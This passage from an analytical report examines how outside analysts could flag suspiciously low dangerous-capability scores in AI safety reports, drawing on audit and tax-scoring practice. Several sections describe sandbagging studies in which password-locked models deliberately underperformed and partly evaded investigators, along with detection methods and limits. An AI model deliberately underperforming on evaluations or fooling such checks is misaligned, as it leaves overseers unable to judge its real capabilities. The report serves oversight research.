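The last figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the known scores as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so with ten known, almost half of its errors were zero by definition, and its median error was 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so the distortion was much smaller, and its median error was 5.7 points. They also excluded the newest models in their data from the test, so it doesn't cover the 2026 releases that would be hardest to predict.

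A separate experiment gives some reason to think that analysts can get the margin of error right on average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid ten scores on each of 23 benchmarks and calculated 80% intervals for them. The intervals had a median width of 32 points when five other scores on a benchmark were known, and 23 points when 20 were known. In both cases they contained about 80% of the hidden scores. But the hidden scores did not come from newer models than the known ones, and the intervals treated high and low errors alike, whereas a flag depends only on the low ones.

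A validation of the check itself could follow these steps.

1. **Choose the tests, the prediction method and the cut-off in advance.** Trying several methods and keeping the one with the smallest errors makes those errors look too small, as Zhu acknowledges about part of *One Capability or Many?*
2. **Go through the models in order of release.** For each one, refit the general capability index and the test's curve using only earlier models. Then calculate the new model's index value from its other benchmark scores, without changing the fitted curves. Zhu used a similar safeguard, so that held-out models never influenced the factors used to score them, although he held out random groups instead of the newest models.
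3. **Count the flags.** The flagged share estimates the false-alarm rate if the scores come from careful testers. If some scores are weak, it will usually be too high.
4. **Insert shortfalls of known size.** Subtract 0.5, 1 and 2 logits from each held-out score and count how many reports the check now flags. Real weak runs would be better where they exist, such as the same attempts rescored with a lower spending limit, because a smaller budget doesn't lower every score by the same amount.
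5. **Repeat the test with shortfalls in the earlier scores.** Lowering half of the calibration scores, or all of one developer's, would show how much weak testing the curve or the developer effect absorbs.

An analyst could start by estimating the false-alarm rate on general benchmarks, treating each in turn as the dangerous-capability test and leaving it out of the index. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so deliberate under-elicitation should be rare and most flags should be false alarms. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have published their code and scores, and their August 2026 update has 4,905 scores from 129 models.

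The next step would be to repeat the procedure on real dangerous-capability tests, which have far fewer scores. If the first 10 of the 22 Cybench scores were used for the initial calibration, only 12 would be left to predict, and a 5% cut-off should produce 0.6 false flags among them on average. With 60 predictions, three flags would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%. Measuring a 5% rate to within 2 points either way would take about 450 independent predictions. Combining many tests would help, but less than their number suggests, because results for the same model are correlated. For now, such a validation could show that the check is badly miscalibrated, but not that its false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

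### What the errors cost

The usual 5% cut-off is only a convention, and a better way to choose one is to weigh the harm from false flags against the harm from misses. A false flag takes up the developer's staff time and may require new test runs. If the analyst publishes it, it can also damage the developer's reputation. Too many false flags may lead developers and readers to ignore the true ones. A miss can leave a model in use with weaker safeguards than its real abilities require.

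Suppose a miss costs *K* times as much as a false flag. Flagging a report is worthwhile if the probability that it is under-elicited exceeds 1/(1 + *K*). If a share *q* of reports is under-elicited by *δ* logits each, the best cut-off for the residual is

−[*δ*/2 + (*s*²/*δ*) ln((1 − *q*)/(*qK*))].

The table applies this to the worked example, with 10% of reports short by 1 logit.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false flag | Flag scores below | False-alarm rate | Share of 1-logit shortfalls caught |
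|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| 3 times | 51% | 5% | 73% |
| 10 times | 57% | 14% | 88% |
| 30 times | 62% | 28% | 95% |

The 5% cut-off therefore suits an analyst who thinks a miss is about three times as bad as a false flag. For a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, that ratio seems low if a flag only leads to a private letter with a few questions, but it may be too high if a flag leads to a public statement that a developer's safety report looks suspicious.

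An analyst can use different cut-offs for different responses to a flag. Asking the developer a private question takes little effort, so a 15% false-alarm rate may be acceptable. An expensive rerun or a public statement calls for either a stricter cut-off or an unsatisfactory answer to the private question. The analyst should set the cut-offs before seeing the reports, because it would otherwise be easy to choose one that flags or spares a particular developer.

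How much a miss matters also depends on the developer's safety threshold. Suppose the developer in the worked example treats 50% as a sign of danger and reports 40%. A shortfall of 1 logit would mean the model could score 64%, so weak testing might have changed the safety decision. If the threshold were 90%, the same shortfall would probably not have affected that decision. An analyst with limited time should therefore begin with flagged reports whose score is below the developer's threshold and whose expected score is above it.

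## How do financial and tax auditors use unexpected numbers?

Financial auditors and tax authorities have compared reported figures with expected ones for decades. They have records of what caused many of the anomalies, whereas analysts checking AI reports would have no such records. Their rules and results show how to handle a surprising number and how often such numbers turn out to be wrong.

### Expectations in a financial audit

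In an analytical procedure, an auditor estimates a figure from its relationship with other data and compares the estimate with the accounts. Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing 520, which the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued as *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2305*, a standard of the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The procedure is much the same under both.

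1. The auditor decides whether the relationship is plausible and predictable enough for the figure in question.
2. The auditor assesses the reliability of the data behind the estimate. Data from outside the company generally count for more, as do data from employees who aren't responsible for the audited figure.
3. The auditor calculates the expected figure and judges whether it is precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts.
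4. While still planning the work, the auditor decides how large a difference to accept without investigation.
5. The auditor compares the two figures and investigates any larger difference, by asking management and then looking for evidence that supports or contradicts the answer.

Payroll is a standard example because it depends directly on staff numbers and pay rates. Suppose a company's personnel records show 200 employees from January to June and 220 from July to December. Average pay is $3,000 a month and rises by 4% in July. The expected payroll is $3.60 million for the first half of the year and $4.12 million for the second, or $7.72 million in total. The auditor decides to accept a difference of up to $150,000 between this total and the recorded payroll.

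The accounts show $8.05 million, about $332,000 more than expected. Management attributes the difference to overtime on a large order. The overtime records support $120,000 of that, but the remaining $212,000 is still more than the auditor decided to accept. The auditor examines individual payments and finds that the company kept paying ten people who left in June. Their pay for six months comes to $187,200, and the rest of the difference is too small to pursue. If the auditor had accepted management's explanation, which was partly true, the payments to former employees would have gone unnoticed.

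Other relationships are less exact. FRC regards an estimate of rental income based on the number of flats, the rents and the vacancy rate as persuasive evidence. It considers comparing profit margins a less persuasive check on revenue, though useful alongside other tests. PCAOB adds that relationships are harder to predict in an unstable environment, or when management can choose how much to spend, as with advertising or maintenance.

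Both standards also limit what auditors can conclude from the comparison. When auditors see a significant risk of misstatement, the PCAOB considers analytical procedures alone unlikely to give them enough evidence. It also considers these procedures poorly suited to detecting fraud on their own, because managers who override the company's controls can adjust the figures until the relationship looks normal. If nobody can explain a difference, the auditor has to use other tests to find out whether the accounts are wrong.

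The PCAOB proposed stricter rules in June 2024. According to its project page, *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, the proposal would have barred "circular auditing", in which the auditor derives the expected figure from the company's own figure. It would also have capped the difference an auditor could accept between the two figures. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, opposed the cap in *PCAOB Substantive Analytical Procedures Proposal* (2024). In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* reported that the board's new leaders had dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects. The board's November agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no project on analytical procedures, so the text adopted in 2003 still applies.

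The international rules may become stricter. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published a draft revision of ISA 520 in August 2026. According to the Australian standard-setter's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the draft would cap the accepted difference at performance materiality, which auditors set below materiality to allow for errors they don't find. The IAASB is taking comments until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for late 2027.

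### How many errors these comparisons find

In *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* (1982), Hylas and Ashton examined 281 errors that had led to corrections in 152 audits. Auditors had first spotted about 27% of them through analytical procedures. That is a good result for an inexpensive method, but the study could only count errors that auditors eventually found, so it doesn't show what share of all errors these procedures detect.

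Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting errors of known size in accounts and counting how many a procedure finds. They can also estimate it roughly by arithmetic. Suppose an auditor uses a regression to predict each month's sales from the quantity of goods shipped, and correct monthly figures differ from the predictions with a standard deviation of $100,000. Suppose also that the company has overstated its annual sales by $300,000. The auditor can compare recorded sales with the predictions month by month or as an annual total. Either way, the auditor sets the cut-off so that a year of correct figures has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

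| Location of the $300,000 error | Chance of detection, month by month | Chance of detection, annual total |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | about 65% | 22% |
| Spread evenly over twelve months | about 10% | 22% |

The calculation assumes that the monthly differences are independent and normally distributed. The PCAOB advises that monthly comparisons are generally more effective than annual ones, but in this example that is true only if the error is concentrated in a few months. An analyst of AI reports faces the same choice between examining each test separately and averaging the residuals.

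### Scoring tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of the tax returns it receives, so it uses a score to help choose which ones to audit. *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999), a report by the congressional watchdog then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the system as it worked in the 1990s. The IRS scored every individual return using a set of formulas called the discriminant function, or DIF. The higher the score, the more likely an audit was to change the tax. Returns above a national cut-off went into a pool, and experienced auditors reviewed the highest-scoring ones. They either accepted a return as filed or sent it on for audit and marked the parts to examine.

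According to *The audit lottery, or preparing for the TCMP audit*, the IRS updated the formulas using thorough audits of returns chosen at random for its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. If it had learned only from returns that already looked suspicious, it would have known little about errors in the rest. Random audits also show how common errors are overall. A later sample for the National Research Program contained 46,007 returns, and the IRS selected 89% of them for a field audit.

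GAO measured the results of 1.07 million audits of returns that the IRS received between 1992 and 1994. The "no-change rate" is the share of audits that left the reported tax unchanged.

| Reason for selecting the return | Audits | No-change rate | Average extra tax recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIF score | 631,118 | 26% | $2,883 |
| Projects on particular issues or groups | 132,774 | 19% | $3,772 |
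| Referrals, such as from state tax agencies | 103,628 | 16% | $10,091 |
| Questionable tax preparer | 89,938 | 15% | $1,999 |
| Manual selection | 61,366 | 28% | $2,924 |
| Other | 51,341 | 16% | $2,843 |

About three quarters of the DIF-selected audits therefore changed the tax. The 26% is the share of selected returns that proved correct, not a false-alarm rate. It reflects the reviewers' judgement as well as the score, since they had already removed some returns. A change in tax doesn't imply dishonesty, because taxpayers also make mistakes, some in the government's favour. The IRS estimated that individuals overreported $4.9 billion in tax for 2001 and underreported $80.3 billion.

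Specific information about a return often worked better than the general score. Audits of returns from tax preparers whom the IRS already considered questionable had a no-change rate 11 percentage points lower than audits of DIF-selected returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that audits of returns with large business losses were also more productive than audits of DIF-selected returns, and suggested further research on whether the IRS should focus on them. For AI reports, evidence that a developer used a broken harness or a very small token budget may similarly be more informative than the residual.

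The IRS has since developed models that learn what is normal from current returns without using past audit results. One of them, the Line Anomaly Recommender, gives a risk score to each line of a company's tax return and to the return as a whole. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for determining whether the new models chose returns to audit better than the old methods did. TIGTA recommended using audit results to monitor and improve the models, and the IRS agreed.

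The four-step check would also start without confirmed cases, so its users should record the outcome of every flag. They should be careful with early results. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits resulting in no change tend to finish sooner, so the no-change rate for recent years may fall as the remaining audits close. The same could happen with flags on AI reports, because a developer might explain a harmless difference in one letter, while confirming weak testing could take months of new runs.

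### A score for accounting fraud

Fraud scores are designed to detect something rare. Beneish's *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999) combined eight measures from published accounts into what analysts now call the M-score. One measure is whether customers' unpaid bills have grown faster than sales, which can be a sign of invented revenue. At one of the cut-offs Beneish considered, the score flagged 76% of the manipulators and 17.5% of the other companies in the data used to fit it. Among later companies held out from the fitting, it identified roughly half of the manipulators.

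Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies manipulate their earnings. Even with the better figures, the M-score would flag about 8 of them along with 173 honest companies, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong. A score above the cut-off is therefore a reason to read a company's accounts closely, but weak grounds for accusing anyone. A much smaller share of DIF's selections were wrong, partly because errors on tax returns are far more common than accounting fraud and partly because people reviewed the returns before the audit.

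### What carries over to AI reports

An analyst can apply much of the auditor's method unchanged: set the acceptable difference before reading the report, write down how the expected score was calculated, and ask for evidence to support any explanation the developer gives. The proposed rule against circular auditing corresponds to leaving the predicted test out of the capability index. Auditors also prefer data from people who aren't responsible for the audited figure, so an analyst might also find out who ran the general benchmarks. If the developer's product team ran them and its safety team ran the biology tests, one team's carelessness is less likely to have lowered both sets of scores.

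Auditors base the acceptable difference on the size of error that would matter, whereas the earlier examples based it mostly on the ordinary scatter between models. If the expected figure is too imprecise to reveal such an error, auditors use other tests. Suppose that a shortfall of half a logit could change a safety decision. Catching 80% of such shortfalls with a 5% false-alarm rate would require a total prediction error of no more than about 0.20 logits. The worked example assumed 0.45, and scatter between models alone contributed 0.32. By an auditor's standards, the prediction is too imprecise to show that a reported score is sound.

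Auditors also use analytical procedures at the start of an audit to decide where to look. An expected score is precise enough for that, since it only has to identify the reports that most need examination. But a report gains little credibility when its score is close to the expected one, whereas a payroll figure close to a good estimate may need little further testing.

The relationship is less dependable for AI models. Payroll follows from staff numbers and pay rates almost by definition, but a model can improve in mathematics without improving in virology. Developers also choose what goes into the training data, much as managers choose how much to spend on advertising. The relationship may change quickly too. The IRS based a DIF formula for unreported income on tax returns for 1974 and updated it with returns for 1985, whereas AISI's estimate of how fast cyber capability was growing was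 out of date within months.

The number of cases differs even more. If the 46,007 returns in the National Research Program had been a simple random sample, the IRS could have measured an error rate of 5% to within about 0.2 percentage points. An analyst with 22 Cybench scores can't tell a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 10%. More reports will accumulate, but tests saturate and models change, so old scores become much less useful for calibration.

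Auditors and tax officials can also examine the records behind a figure. In the audits that GAO studied, IRS staff met taxpayers and went through their books. Most readers of a system card can't see the underlying records or demand access to them.

Analysts of AI evaluations would find it harder than the IRS does to keep their method secret. The IRS doesn't publish the exact DIF formulas, so taxpayers can't easily adjust a return to avoid selection. The ECI and its code are public, so a developer could calculate its model's expected score before testing. In the worked example, with its 50% cut-off, the developer could stop improving its harness once the model reached 52%. An analyst could keep the cut-off private until the developer has published its report, but the developer could still estimate it. Hiding the whole method would prevent this, but would also stop others from finding mistakes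 in the prediction.

AI testing has no counterpart to the random audits. Nobody appears to choose developers' reports at random and repeat their tests with strong elicitation, so the check's miss rate is unknown. Developers publish far fewer reports than taxpayers file returns, so a random sample would give only a rough estimate. But with so few reports, it might be practical to repeat at least one test from every major one.

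Even thorough repeats of an AI test would leave some ability undiscovered, because both testers may miss the same ability. Tax audits have the same limitation. The IRS assumes that its random audits miss errors and adjusts its estimates to account for them. A later GAO report on the tax years 2014 to 2016 notes that this adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the final estimate is therefore tax that the auditors did not find, and GAO criticised the IRS for not having analysed why.

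## How can a flag be resolved?

In the worked example, the analyst flagged a reported score of 40% because the expected score was 68%. Explaining the gap could require as little as one letter to the developer or as much as retraining the model. The steps below are ordered from least to most effort, and an analyst can stop once the evidence accounts for the shortfall.

### Questions and transcripts

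The first step is to ask the developer which checkpoint it tested, whether safeguards were on, which tools the harness provided, how many tokens and attempts the model had, and how refusals and cheating were scored.

The analyst can then check whether the differences the developer reports are large enough to explain the residual of −1.16 logits. Suppose the developer allowed one attempt per task, while the calibration models had ten. On InterCode-CTF, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised scores by 0.6 to 0.8 logits. Adding 0.7 to the residual gives −0.46, which is within the ordinary range. The developer should support its answer with evidence, such as the configuration file and the logs of some runs. Even if the explanation holds, the developer should rerun the test when the corrected score, about 57% here, would cross its safety threshold.

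The second step is to read the transcripts and count refusals, tool errors and runs that stopped at the token limit. If the model refused 30% of the tasks regardless of difficulty, its 40% score means it solved 57% of the tasks it attempted (0.40 / 0.7), and refusals alone would explain the flag.

Transcripts are good evidence of such faults but poor evidence of a model's intentions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which held back on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 working hours to identify those two, mainly by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

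One of the honest models was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. The investigators expected it to perform better, so they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reader identified another honest model's 49.9% accuracy as a possible sign that it was aiming for an inconspicuous score. Anyone who reads transcripts because of a flag also expects the model to do better. Mixing in transcripts from unflagged models, without telling the readers which are which, would help.

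### Results question by question

The third step requires the result for each question, so that an analyst can look for answers that don't fit the model's total score. Suppose that models of a certain ability have a 90% chance of solving each of three easy questions and a 10% chance of solving each of three hard ones. Such a model would score 50% by solving only the easy questions or only the hard ones. The probability of the first result is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the probability of the second is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

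A person-fit statistic measures how unusual a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is. It takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the average for models of the same ability and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means the model failed questions that should have been easy for it and solved some that should have been hard.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, tested this method on language models. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty and slope with an equation of the same form as the ECI's. For the audit, they used 196 questions from HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

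The researchers then told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every question, and in others only to one category of harm or to questions containing a certain phrase.

At a 10% false-alarm rate, the person-fit statistic detected 90% of the runs in which models changed their behaviour in one category, and 97% of those in which a phrase triggered the change. It detected only 35% of the runs in which models were more cautious throughout, because their answers resembled those of a model with a different ability. That rate was 18 to 20% with two wordings of the instruction and 70% with the third, which gave the model an incentive.

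A second test compared the model's ability, estimated from 40 questions, with an earlier estimate for the same model. Uniform caution moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, and the test caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Selective caution moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. Together, the two tests caught 94 to 97% of the runs of each kind, although using two tests also raises the chance of a false alarm.

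These rates may not hold for dangerous-capability tests. The models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned in training to hold back could be harder to detect. The benchmarks also measure safe behaviour, so the extra caution raised the models' scores, whereas a sandbagging model would lower its score on a test of hacking or virology. Few dangerous-capability tests have results from close to 192 models, so estimates of each question's difficulty would be much less certain.

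The method might still help detect weak testing by developers. If a tool is broken, the model should fail even the easy tasks that need it, which would produce an unusual pattern of failures. A small token budget would be harder to detect because it mostly affects long tasks. If those are also the hardest tasks, the model would just look less capable.

The order of a model's scores may also help distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, modelled an agent that gains from dangerous actions but loses the chance to continue once its total danger score reaches a threshold. Under a lenient threshold, the agent's best strategy was to choose the most dangerous action for the first 5 to 10 of 50 rounds and then hold back. They developed a statistical test that uses only the sequence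 of scores to distinguish this strategy from a lack of ability, but tried it only on simulated agents. In many real tests, a model sees each task separately and doesn't know its running total, so this pattern might not appear.

### Running the test again

The fourth step is for someone else to repeat the test, preferably twice, first with the developer's settings and then with the settings used for the calibration models.

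- If the first rerun gives about 60%, something probably went wrong in the developer's own run.
- If the first gives 40% and the second 64%, the developer's settings explain most of the shortfall. The new residual is only −0.18 logits.
- If both give about 40%, the model may lack the ability or be holding it back, or both testers may have missed something.

The testers have to run the same version of the model as the developer did. If the developer shares the model's answers to each question, the testers can check this by comparing them with their own results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests this idea. The researchers compared answers to 500 questions with stored ones and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models that they had accessed online.

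Luck can also make the second score higher than the first. On 200 tasks, two independent runs of a model that solves about 40% will often differ by 5 points and occasionally by 10. Bad luck is more likely to have lowered a flagged score than a typical one. In the worked example, luck with the questions accounts for about 11% of the variance in the residual, so a properly tested model with a reported score of 40% should score about 43% on a new set of 200 similar questions. If the test had only 40 questions, luck would account for about 38% of the variance, and the score should rise to 51% even though the first test was sound.

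Testers should also choose their settings in advance. In the auditing games, investigators tried many prompts on each model, and even irrelevant ones, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of honest models. If a tester tries twenty prompts and reports the best result, almost any model will appear under-elicited.

### Training the model on the test

The last and most expensive step is to train the model on the tested tasks and see how much its score rises. For a closed model, outsiders need the developer's help. The training also requires correct solutions, which may be hazardous.

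In the second phase of the auditing games, the investigators had another 80 working hours and could train the models. They trained each model on a single worked solution from a test and then retested it. This restored the full performance of one sandbagging model, which they had missed in the first phase. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on hacking exercises. The investigators ran out of time to apply the method to those exercises, and this time they concluded that the model was not sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on it after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

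But the training also raised the scores of honest models. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the investigators still believed it was sandbagging. They classified two of the five models correctly in this phase. A rise after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

The size of the rise can also mislead. The password raised the second sandbagging model's score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was probably new skill or better elicitation. The problem was extreme in noughts and crosses, where most models came close to a perfect score after training because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example.

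A better measure is how much more the flagged model gains from the same training than similar models do. If it gains 1.5 logits and five comparable models gain between 0.2 and 0.6, ordinary under-elicitation is a less likely explanation. The training should also use tasks from the flagged test, because training on other tests restored most of the performance of the model that held back broadly, but almost none of the performance of the one that held back only on hacking.

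The game is too small to give error rates. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that holds back for its own reasons. Such a model might recognise the training and behave differently during it.

### Telling the causes apart

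Apart from the honest causes described earlier, such as filtered training data, a low score may be due to an accident, the developer's wish to save money, the developer's wish for a low score, or the model's own underperformance. The table lists evidence that would help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Settings and transcripts | Effect of a careful rerun | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
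| Accident | Broken tools, lost answers or unnoticed refusals | Score rises once the fault is gone | The same fault in other tests that used the harness |
| Economy | Low token limit or few attempts | Score rises with a larger budget | Similar limits on tests where a high score attracts customers |
| Developer's intent | Weaker set-up than on other tests, without a practical reason | Score rises | Higher internal scores missing from the report, or messages and testimony about the decision |
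| Model's own underperformance | Normal set-up, sometimes with reasoning about being in a test | Little change | Unusually large gain from training |
| Real lack of ability | Normal set-up and ordinary mistakes | Little change | Ordinary gain from training |

Scores alone can't separate the first three causes. A developer that allowed 2 million tokens per task may have wanted to save money or to stay below a threshold, and the score would be the same either way. Even a smaller budget for the cyber test than for other tests could be innocent, since long cyber tasks cost more to run. Judging intent requires knowing what the developer knew and when. If an early run scored 62% and the team then cut the budget and reported 40%, that would be strong evidence of intent, but an outsider would only learn of it from internal logs or an employee.

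Evidence about the model is less conclusive. If a model writes in its reasoning that it should do badly, that is a strong sign of sandbagging, but neither of the sandbagging models in the final game wrote anything so explicit. Measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one of them, but also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust the measurements enough to rely on them.

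The categories can also overlap. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse might remove its open refusals but leave it giving poor answers. The same could happen after a failed attempt to make a model unlearn something. In both cases the model would underperform because of its developer's mistake, though neither the model nor the developer intended it.

A developer can act before it knows why the original score was low. If a fair rerun gives 64% instead of 40%, the developer should base its safeguards on the higher score. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks to remove possible sandbagging, because that is easier than proving it occurred.

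### Who can demand the records?

Anyone can write to a developer, and anyone with access to a public model can try to rerun the evaluation. Getting internal logs, unpublished results or staff interviews requires legal power or the developer's consent.

The European Commission has the most direct legal route. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission can require technical documentation and other information, by simple request or formal decision. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 also allows it to evaluate the model itself, so in principle it could order a rerun.

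Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent these requests on 24 August. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating those models. The office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which an analyst or a worried employee might use.

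ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models, and was still analysing the replies in November. On 6 November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said formal investigations were possible. None of the requests made public so far appears to concern an unexpectedly low score.

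The extent of these powers before a model goes on sale is also disputed. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the office would not apply the rules during testing unless a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The powers might therefore not cover an under-elicited test of a model used only internally.

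In the United States, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no enforcement mechanism. The auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's internal controls work, which may not include checking how hard the company tried on a biology test.

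Federal and state authorities can go further if they suspect a company has broken the law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state could seek internal records through the court, but only those relevant to its case.

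California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. But it doesn't give outsiders a right to inspect tests or require an independent audit, so the records would be examined after a flag only if the attorney general took up the matter.

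Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access to its internal systems, so they are more likely to see the evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have about the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

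External review is more restricted for biology, where a check on low scores could be particularly useful. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it has less access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

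Depending on the assessment, OpenAI's four outside assessors can see model checkpoints, source code and evaluation data, and talk to staff. This access would be enough for most of the steps above, but their assignments mainly concern alignment and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert their developer's control. That project could uncover sandbagging by a model, but probably not a small token budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

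Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. The proposal concerns loss of control over AI, but the approach would also suit a flagged score. For example, an evaluator with access to the logs could check a claim that a model solves 40% of a cyber test with the best elicitation the developer could manage. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over which risks evaluators investigate. An outside analyst would therefore have to persuade the developer or one of its evaluators to investigate the flagged score.
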